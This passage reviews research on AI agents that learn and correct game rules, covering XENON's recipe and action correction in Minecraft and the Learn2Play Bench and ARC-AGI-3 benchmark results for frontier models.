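In the self-correcting version, the model can try to fix its recipe after repeated failures. The prompt shows its earlier recipe, the failed action, the inventory at the time, and the true recipes of similar items that the agent has already obtained. To correct an action, the model first writes an explanation of the failure, then chooses again with that explanation in its context.

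One example in the paper involves iron nuggets, which players craft from an iron ingot. The character was carrying two ingots, but the model chose to mine for nuggets. When that failed, the model attributed the failure to a lack of iron ore, although the inventory contained two pieces of ore. It then chose to mine again.

The charcoal example is less clear. The model listed eight oak logs as the recipe, and listed them again after the agent tried to craft charcoal and failed. Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure to correct a false belief. But players make charcoal by smelting logs in a furnace, so the ingredient was right and the action was wrong. The inventory in the prompt also contained only two logs, so the attempt didn't test the eight-log recipe. The failure alone didn't show whether the ingredient, the quantity or the action needed to change.

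### Ruling out actions first

XENON deals with this ambiguity by testing the actions before it changes the recipe. For each item v and each action a (mine, craft or smelt), it counts the successes S(a, v) and the failures F(a, v). It marks the action as invalid once

F(a, v) ≥ S(a, v) + x₀,

where x₀ is 2 by default. An action that has never worked is out after two failures, while one that has worked five times is out after seven.

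If an action has worked for an item before and is still valid, the software reuses it without prompting the model. Otherwise the model chooses an action, with examples of what worked for the three items whose names are most similar. The prompt lists only the actions that the software hasn't ruled out, so after two failures the model can no longer choose "mine" for iron nuggets. For charcoal, the software would rule out "craft" after two failures and could then try "smelt" without changing the recipe. The character in the example already had a furnace and coal.

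When all three actions are invalid, the software treats the recipe as wrong. It writes a new one and resets the counts to zero, since an action that failed with the old ingredients might work with the new ones.

XENON rules out an action only after two failures (x₀ = 2) because the controller sometimes fails at a correct step. If each attempt at a correct step fails independently with probability f, the chance of ruling out the right action before its first success is f^x₀, or 9% when f is 30%. Raising x₀ to 4 would cut that to less than 1%, but every wrong action would take four failures to rule out.

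### Borrowing a recipe from similar items

To write the new recipe, the software finds the three items the agent has already obtained whose names are most similar to the target item's, and combines everything they required. The new recipe calls for one of each tool and 2C of each material, where C is a count that goes up with every revision. The agent often gathers things it doesn't need, but that only takes extra time. Once the agent obtains the item, the software replaces the guess with what the agent used, as DECKARD does.

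In an experiment in the 2025 version, Lee and colleagues changed every recipe that required gold ingots to require gold nuggets instead. The agent kept failing with ingots and eventually found that a golden pickaxe now took nuggets. It then used that recipe as a precedent for the other golden items.

Similar names don't guarantee similar recipes, though. In the charcoal prompt, the three similar items were coal, a furnace and a diamond. These require pickaxes, cobblestone and a crafting table but no logs, so a revision based on them would have made charcoal's recipe worse. This is another reason to test the actions first.

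If C rises above 3, XENON flags the item as one that may not exist. It then rewrites the recipes of everything that depends on the item, so that the agent can try crafting without it. The flagged item gets a fallback recipe, eight of every material the agent has ever used in crafting, in case it is real but hard to obtain. XENON never removes an item from its graph, but it explores the items with the fewest revisions first, so flagged items come last.

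### What one invented item costs

Suppose the model's graph includes an "iron plate", made from iron ingots, and lists it as an ingredient of shears. Minecraft has no iron plate, so all three actions fail twice and each version of the recipe costs six failures. The number of versions the agent has to try depends on where the count starts:

| Failures so far | If C starts at 0 | If C starts at 1 |
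|---|---|---|
| 6 | new recipe, 2 of each material | new recipe, 4 of each material |
| 12 | new recipe, 4 of each material | new recipe, 6 of each material |
| 18 | new recipe, 6 of each material | flagged |
| 24 | flagged | |

In general, with |A| actions, a flagging threshold c₀ and a starting count C₀,

failures before the flag = |A| · x₀ · (c₀ + 1 − C₀).

Lee and colleagues flag an item when its revision count, C, exceeds three. This happens at the third revision, after 18 failures, because their pseudocode starts C at 1 and, according to the main text, the software raises C before comparing it with the threshold. A reader who assumed that C starts at 0 would expect four revisions and 24 failures. The final pseudocode for the revision step omits the line that raises C, so as written it would never flag an item. The 2025 version includes that line before the comparison, which supports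 the figure of 18.

At 18 failures each, six invented items would lead to 108 failed attempts. With an error like Voyager's "No item named acacia axe", an agent needs only one failed attempt to learn that the item does not exist. Looking up the name beforehand avoids that attempt too.

The number of failures needed to flag a recipe also grows with the number of actions, because each action has to fail first. With 45 actions, flagging the iron plate would take 270 failures. When Lee and colleagues added actions such as "harvest" and "hunt", XENON still learned the recipes, but it needed about 10,000 steps with 45 actions, compared with 1,400 with three. Increasing the number of goals from 67 to 120 had a much smaller effect, raising the total to about 2,600 steps. As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest revising a recipe after a fixed number of failures, whichever actions the agent has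 tried.

### Changing the rules

To test the corrections without interference from the controller, Lee and colleagues used MC-TextWorld, a text version of Minecraft in which a valid action always succeeds if the agent has the requirements. They changed recipes by replacing one ingredient with another chosen at random, and changed actions so that the agent had to mine or smelt an item it would normally craft. The strongest change altered the rules for seven of the 16 items that the agent could have obtained using its initial knowledge.

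Each agent's score is its graph accuracy, the share of the 67 goals for which its stored recipe was exactly right, including quantities. The table shows the average score over 15 runs, after 3,000 steps. "Model" means that the model corrected the recipes while the rest of XENON stayed the same.

| Recipe correction | Action correction | Normal rules | Recipes changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
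|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON | Model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XENON | None | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model | XENON | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| None | XENON | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| None | None | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

XENON learned about 65 of the 67 recipes under every set of rules. When the model corrected the recipes instead, accuracy was 0.57 in the normal game, barely better than the 0.53 without recipe correction. With changed recipes, accuracy fell to 0.30, still more than twice the 0.13 without correction. The model's corrections therefore helped somewhat, although Lee and colleagues describe them as ineffective.

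The difference between normal and changed rules is larger for correcting actions. The model scored 0.93 under normal rules, but once the valid actions changed, it scored 0.12 with or without its corrections. A model inclined to craft a tool will rarely propose smelting it, and XENON's software reaches smelting only by ruling out the other actions.

Seven altered items can do this much damage because other items depend on them, as Lee and colleagues point out for the stone and iron pickaxes.

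In another test, the rules changed halfway through. The software told the agents which seven items had changed, but not how. The self-correcting agent then relearned 80% of the changed recipes, against 49% for DECKARD. Being told which items had changed evidently helped the model. But a version of ADAM, which gathers a stock of every material before trying anything new, relearned 83%. When the valid actions had changed, none of these three agents relearned any of the seven items. XENON relearned all seven in every case.

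Agents also needed correction when they started with a correct reference. Lee and colleagues gave every agent the true recipes of the normal game and then changed the rules, which made the reference outdated, like an old wiki. XENON obtained far more of the goal items than the other agents.

### Is the model needed at all?

XENON still uses the model to make first guesses at recipes and to choose actions when it hasn't settled on one. To measure how much the second use matters, Lee and colleagues gave several agents the true recipes for items that use redstone, a mineral for building machinery, so the agents only had to choose actions. Each agent had 300 steps.

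Neither the model alone nor the self-correcting version ever succeeded, even with three actions to choose from. The self-correcting version kept choosing the wrong action for redstone itself. An agent that chose at random but ruled out actions that kept failing did well with the short list, but became slow and unreliable as the list grew. XENON succeeded every time, in about 50 steps, whether it had three actions or 45. The model's knowledge therefore helped on long lists, but only after the software had removed the actions that kept failing.

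### How far the result extends

These experiments show that one small model, with 7 billion parameters, couldn't reliably correct itself when its failures came without explanations. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which models held on to false beliefs, but their own experiments never explain a failure to the model or test a larger one, so they don't show how a large model would do with detailed error messages.

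With a smaller model, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters), XENON's accuracy stayed close to perfect, even when the three human-written plans were reduced to one. The self-correcting agent got substantially worse with a smaller model and poorer initial knowledge. If self-correction depends that much on the model, a stronger model might well do better at it.

GPT-4 corrected the acacia axe in Voyager, and GPT-4-turbo learned the altered recipes in ADAM, but both had much better information than Qwen did here. Testing a small and a large model with each kind of feedback would show whether model size or the missing explanation matters more.

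In the direct comparison with XENON in full Minecraft, the self-correcting agent was also at a disadvantage because it picked its exploration goals at random, while XENON picked the ones that looked easiest. Some of the gap between them could therefore come from the order of the goals. The comparison in the table above avoids this problem because only the correction methods differ.

### When the controller fails too

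In full Minecraft, XENON's accuracy depended heavily on the controller. It reached about 0.9 with ready-made Mineflayer functions, but only about 0.6 (40 of the 67 recipes) in MineRL, where it used STEVE-1, a model trained to follow short written instructions with keyboard and mouse. The self-correcting agent and DECKARD both levelled off at around 0.4 in either setting.

The result for invented items in MineRL is harder to interpret. Twelve items in the initial graph depended on an ingredient that did not exist. Lee and colleagues say they report the "number" of these for which each agent learned the right recipe, "out of 12", but XENON's figure is 0.33. This is more likely a ratio than an average count over several runs, because 0.33 matches 4/12 and two similar tables in the paper give ratios, one out of 51 items and one out of 7. The 51 items are all the goals that the initial graph made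 unobtainable, and XENON learned 51% of them, or 26. Adding the 16 goals that were obtainable from the start gives 42 of 67, or 0.63, which agrees with the overall accuracy.

XENON therefore probably learned four of the twelve, and the other agents learned none. If the twelve are among the 51, XENON learned 22 of the remaining 39, or 56%. It recovered from invented ingredients less often than from ordinary mistakes, at least with this controller.

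One reason may be that the last-resort recipe requires eight of every material the agent has used, including gold, and STEVE-1 never collected more than seven pieces of gold in an episode. The agent therefore could never carry out its last-resort plan for a flagged item in MineRL. This is harmless when the item does not exist, as with an iron plate, but XENON also flagged the six redstone items, which are real. It learned none of them in MineRL, five with Mineflayer and all six in MC-TextWorld.

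Lee and colleagues also measured how often XENON could make each item in MineRL, first with the recipes it had learned and then with the true ones. Each figure in this selection is a success rate over 36 to 60 episodes, except the ladder's first figure, which comes from 31.

| Item | Learned recipes | True recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 93 | 98 |
| Ladder | 0 | 95 |
| Bucket | 0 | 89 |
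| Iron boots | 94 | 94 |
| Iron chestplate | 0 | 98 |
| Golden chestplate | 0 | 0 |

The controller could make the ladder and the bucket almost every time once it had the right ingredients, so the failures on these items show the effect of a single unlearned recipe. The iron armor results suggest a flaw in the revision method. Boots take four ingots and a chestplate takes eight, but a recipe revised by analogy never requires more than six of a material, because the software flags the item once C passes 3. Only the recipe of last resort requires eight, and STEVE-1 couldn't gather that amount. XENON also failed every time at iron leggings, which take seven ingots, although it nearly always made them when given the true recipe.

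The golden chestplate takes eight gold ingots, so the controller could not have made it even with the correct recipe. During play, the agent would have received the same unexplained failure for it as for the iron chestplate, where the recipe was wrong.

Across all 67 goals, XENON succeeded in 54% of episodes with its learned recipes and 79% with the true ones. Both figures come from a version of MineRL in which iron, gold and diamond ore appear near the character more often than usual. In the standard version, a planner that always chose the correct steps made only 27% of the iron items and none of the gold or diamond ones. When correct steps fail that often, two failures in a row are weak evidence against an action, and XENON could rewrite recipes that were right.

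## Learn2Play Bench: recipes no model has seen

XENON, ADAM and the Mars agents played altered versions of games that were in the models' training data, so much of what the models had learned about those games was still true. Unaltered games can be even worse tests of learning. *TALES* (2025), a benchmark of text adventures, reports that leading models now recall walkthroughs of well-documented games, so part of their score comes from following a memorized plan.

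*Learn2Play Bench* avoids this problem with 20 text games designed from scratch. It dates from October 2026 and covers much newer models than most of the experiments above, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

The agent knows the goal of each game but not the rules, some of which contradict common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and has to learn his tastes from the ones he accepts.

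At every turn, the game describes the situation and lists the valid actions, and the player picks one. As in Mars, this leaves little room for invented items, so the benchmark is mainly about false recipes and other false rules.

An agent plays each game for five episodes (playthroughs), or ten for the five hardest games. It can use whatever it kept from earlier episodes, but the model's weights never change. The agent repeats this process for three trials in total, starting each with no memory.

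The researchers divide each score by a reference score for that game and multiply by 100. The reference is the proven maximum for 14 games and an estimate or partial result for the other six. These six carry 40% of the total weight because each of the hardest games counts three times. An overall score of 80 is therefore only roughly 80% of a perfect player's score.

### Best scores and learning

Let yₜ be an agent's average score in episode t over the three trials, and T the number of episodes. The four measures are:

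best score = average over the trials of each trial's highest score

mean score = (1/T) Σ yₜ

learning gain = average of the last k episodes − average of the first k

learning slope = slope of the straight line that best fits y₁ to y_T

Here k is 2 for the five-episode games and 3 for the ten-episode ones.

An agent can get a high best score without learning, because several attempts give it several chances to do well. When the researchers erased Kimi K3's memory after every episode, its best score was still 54.7, but its learning gain was only 0.3.

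The results also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools and memory. The agents in the next table used OpenCode, an open-source coding program, unless the table names Claude Code or Codex, the equivalents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Player | Best | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
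| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
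| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

The "top human" is a composite of the highest-scoring student in each game, out of the 21 to 30 college students who played it. Each agent's score is an average over three trials, so the comparison favours the humans. The average student did worse than every agent in the table except GPT-5 Mini.

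Five agents had a higher mean score than the top human. The researchers picked the students based on their single best episode, so they may have played badly in others.

Three trials are too few to rank the leading models. Opus 5.5 is 3.9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but the standard deviations between trials are 2.7 and 5.5. Changing the harness had a larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points higher with Codex than with OpenCode. GPT-6 Astra has no Codex result, so its score of 76.2 may understate its ability.

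### GemForge

GemForge, the game most like Minecraft crafting, has players combine ingredients into increasingly valuable gems. It has 11 recipes in three tiers. Five turn raw materials into tier-1 gems, four turn those into tier-2 gems, and two turn tier-2 gems into tier-3 gems. Every recipe takes two ingredients. Any other pair produces slag and uses up both ingredients.

The score depends on what the player holds at the end, and the maximum is 791 points. The recipes stay the same in every episode, so an agent can reuse any it finds. The table gives scores out of 100, with standard deviations over the three trials.

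| Player | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top human | 99.9 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 93.9 ± 9.3 | 39.4 ± 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.6 ± 45.4 | 41.8 ± 32.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 63.8 ± 31.7 | 34.9 ± 18.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 61.8 ± 36.4 | 29.1 ± 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.4 ± 39.3 | 27.4 ± 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.6 ± 43.0 | 22.2 ± 13.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.0 ± 0.7 | 24.7 ± 1.5 |
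| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.1 ± 8.5 | 25.8 ± 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.0 ± 10.3 | 19.0 ± 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.1 ± 21.1 | 12.4 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 ± 18.2 | 13.8 ± 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 20.2 ± 22.0 | 9.0 ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 19.3 ± 11.6 | 5.5 ± 2.5 |

The averages combine very different runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 72.6 ± 45.4, and since no score can exceed 100, two of its three runs must have peaked at about 98 to 100 and the third at about 20. A model's runs may differ this much because finding one more recipe can open up a whole tier.

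Kimi K3 was unusually consistent. All three of its runs peaked in the fifth and last episode, at about 53. Its four measures imply that its average score was about 11 in the first episode, 20 across the next three, and 53 in the last. It was still improving when the test ended, so its best score may reflect the number of episodes more than the limit of what it could learn.

Knowing the recipes isn't enough for a high score either, because a player also has to divide scarce ingredients between them. The logs show that Opus 5 in OpenCode discovered every recipe in at least one trial, possibly after the scored episodes, but its average best score was 32.1.

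### When one failure becomes a rule

Another run of Opus 5 used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt after each episode based on what happened. The run scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points out of 791. The first two episodes average 63.5 points and the last two 83, so the learning gain is positive. On the 100-point scale, however, the gain is only 2.5 and the best score is 10.5.

The agent had tried fusing gems only once, when it combined jade with opal and got slag. By the fifth episode, its prompt contained an instruction never to attempt tier-2 or tier-3 fusion, which ruled out untried combinations, including one that works.

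One failed pair is weak evidence for such a ban. Suppose jade and opal are two of five tier-1 gems, and each tier-2 recipe combines two different tier-1 gems. Four of the ten possible pairs work, so a random first attempt fails 60% of the time. After that failure, four of the nine remaining pairs would still work. An accurate note would have recorded only that jade and opal make slag.

However, the ban can explain only part of the plateau. The score had reached 83 in the third episode, two episodes before the instruction appeared. The agent had already stopped making progress, and the new prompt made it harder to start again.

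Opus 5 in OpenCode, the agent mentioned earlier that decided never to combine tier-3 gems, stopped looking for new recipes after a partial success. It wrongly treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, about 54% of the maximum. Its rule about tier-3 gems may have been correct, since the game's recipes end at tier 3.

Neither mistake produces an error message, and as with the vetoes in WALL-E 2.0, an agent that follows its own ban never tests it.

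The researchers suggest that people explore more than the agents. In the games that stay the same, they compared the three best students with six versions of Opus 5. The average similarity between actions in consecutive episodes was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents (1 means identical). After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, and the agents 52 times out of 238.

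This evidence is suggestive at most. The students are the best performers from a larger group, and 13 out of 39 is a small sample. Also, one of the agents remembers nothing between episodes, so it cannot detect that it is repeating itself.

### Full histories and summaries

If a bad summary can mislead an agent, keeping the original record might work better. The researchers compared six ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next, all with the same model. The simplest, Memory, puts the full history of earlier episodes in the prompt and drops the oldest episodes only when the prompt is full. Reflexion adds written lessons after each episode, and ReasoningBank stores short pieces of reusable reasoning. Agent Workflow Memory keeps only procedures from successful episodes.

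Each cell gives the best score, then the learning gain, over all 20 games.

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history (Memory) | 63.3 / 16.9 | 60.9 / 11.4 | 48.7 / 5.9 |
| Rewritten prompt (EvoTest) | 62.4 / 1.8 | 66.1 / 9.4 | 47.5 / 7.4 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 61.6 / 14.8 | 64.8 / 11.6 | 53.5 / 3.6 |
| Reusable reasoning (ReasoningBank) | 59.9 / 8.3 | 60.2 / 12.3 | 51.9 / −0.4 |
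| Successful procedures (Agent Workflow Memory) | 56.1 / 4.8 | 50.7 / 0.7 | 47.0 / −2.9 |
| Nothing | 54.7 / 0.3 | 53.4 / −5.1 | 48.7 / −0.1 |

With Kimi K3, the full history ranked first in both best score and learning gain. Its lead in best score is under one point, too small to be meaningful given standard deviations of about 4. Its learning gain is clearly higher than EvoTest's but only slightly higher than Reflexion's. The researchers' explanation is that a summary can preserve an early misunderstanding, while the full history keeps the evidence that would correct it.

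With Opus 5, the full history came third on both best score and learning gain. EvoTest had the highest best score and ReasoningBank the largest learning gain, although the leading methods' gains are too close to rank. With GPT-5 Mini, the full history had the highest mean score, 37.3, but its best score was the same as with no memory. Averaged over the three models, the full history led on every measure except best score, where Reflexion was ahead.

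Even for Kimi K3, the advantage didn't extend to GemForge, where the full history reached an average best score of 28.6 and EvoTest reached 81.8. EvoTest must have come close to the maximum in two of its three runs. With Opus 5, however, EvoTest scored only 10.7. EvoTest therefore produced some of the best and some of the worst results in the same game, which suggests that what a summary contains matters more than whether one is used.

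Keeping only successes is a more consistent weakness. Agent Workflow Memory, which does this, ranked last among the five memory methods for all three models, and with two of them its best score was lower than with no memory. The skill library in Mars also kept only successes.

Opus 5 (74.5) and Kimi K3 (68.5) both did better in OpenCode than with any of these methods. OpenCode lets the model look back at earlier feedback, run calculations and check a plan during an episode, so it doesn't depend on a summary written after the previous one. GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode than with no memory, so using these options well seems to require a capable model.

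Rereading a full history at every step is also expensive. With Opus 5 it cost an estimated $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion and $1.17 for EvoTest. The researchers propose, but haven't tested, linking each learned rule to the record it came from, so that an agent could check the evidence for a ban on fusion without rereading everything.

### When the details change between episodes

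Ten of the 20 games, including GemForge, are identical in every episode. In the other ten, the rules stay the same but details such as the menu, the guests or the map change, so an agent can't succeed by memorising what it did last time.

The two groups contain different games, so a direct comparison of their scores is misleading. Opus 5.5's best score was higher in the changing games (84.7) than in the fixed ones (76.1). To isolate the effect of the changes, the researchers also ran the ten changing games with the details held constant. The table compares the learning slopes.

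| Agent | Same details | Changing details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (nine games) | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 learned less than half as fast when the details changed, while the drop for Opus 5 was small enough to be chance. One reason for the difference is visible in the logs. In the tenth episode of the office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned earlier, using the objects on each new boss's desk to predict which actions the boss would like, and scored the maximum of 137. Sonnet 5, which also had 30 actions, tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

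GPT-5 Mini made a cruder mistake in the game about the king. In one trial, it served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three different episodes, although the menu kept changing and the king sometimes rejected that dish. Kimi K3 instead compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out that sourness did not affect his choice.

### ARC-AGI-3

Another test of unfamiliar games, ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026 and uses visual puzzles, has produced much higher scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, with no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs for each level with a human baseline, and 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

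The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how few actions an agent needs to understand and solve a new puzzle, while Learn2Play Bench measures how high an agent scores and how much it improves over repeated attempts.

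Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup. According to ARC Prize, the standard setup carries over only the notes the model decides to write, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

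An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.78% in July. That month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that retained reasoning and compression made a large difference to that model too. Progress on Learn2Play Bench looks slower, since scores in OpenCode rose from 57.0 to 76.2 between the same two models. GPT-6.2 Astra hasn't taken that test, so we can't infer from its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 how it would do in GemForge.

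The difference between the setups resembles the difference between summaries and full histories, because a model that can keep only its notes may leave out something it needs later. But the adapted setup also compresses conversations while preserving reasoning, so it doesn't test only the effect of keeping everything.

Successful ARC-AGI-3 agents store their experience in several ways. The agent in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) tests a guess with a few actions, then stores confirmed rules separately from guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight model and no internet access. Faisal reports that the approach that won the competition's best-paper prize gives the model a complete history and lets it search it with code.

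Zeng and colleagues have the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against the record of play, and plan with it. A wrong prediction is a reason to revise the program. With GPT-5.6 Sol, their agent scored 95.35% on the public puzzles, compared with 13.33% for the model alone.
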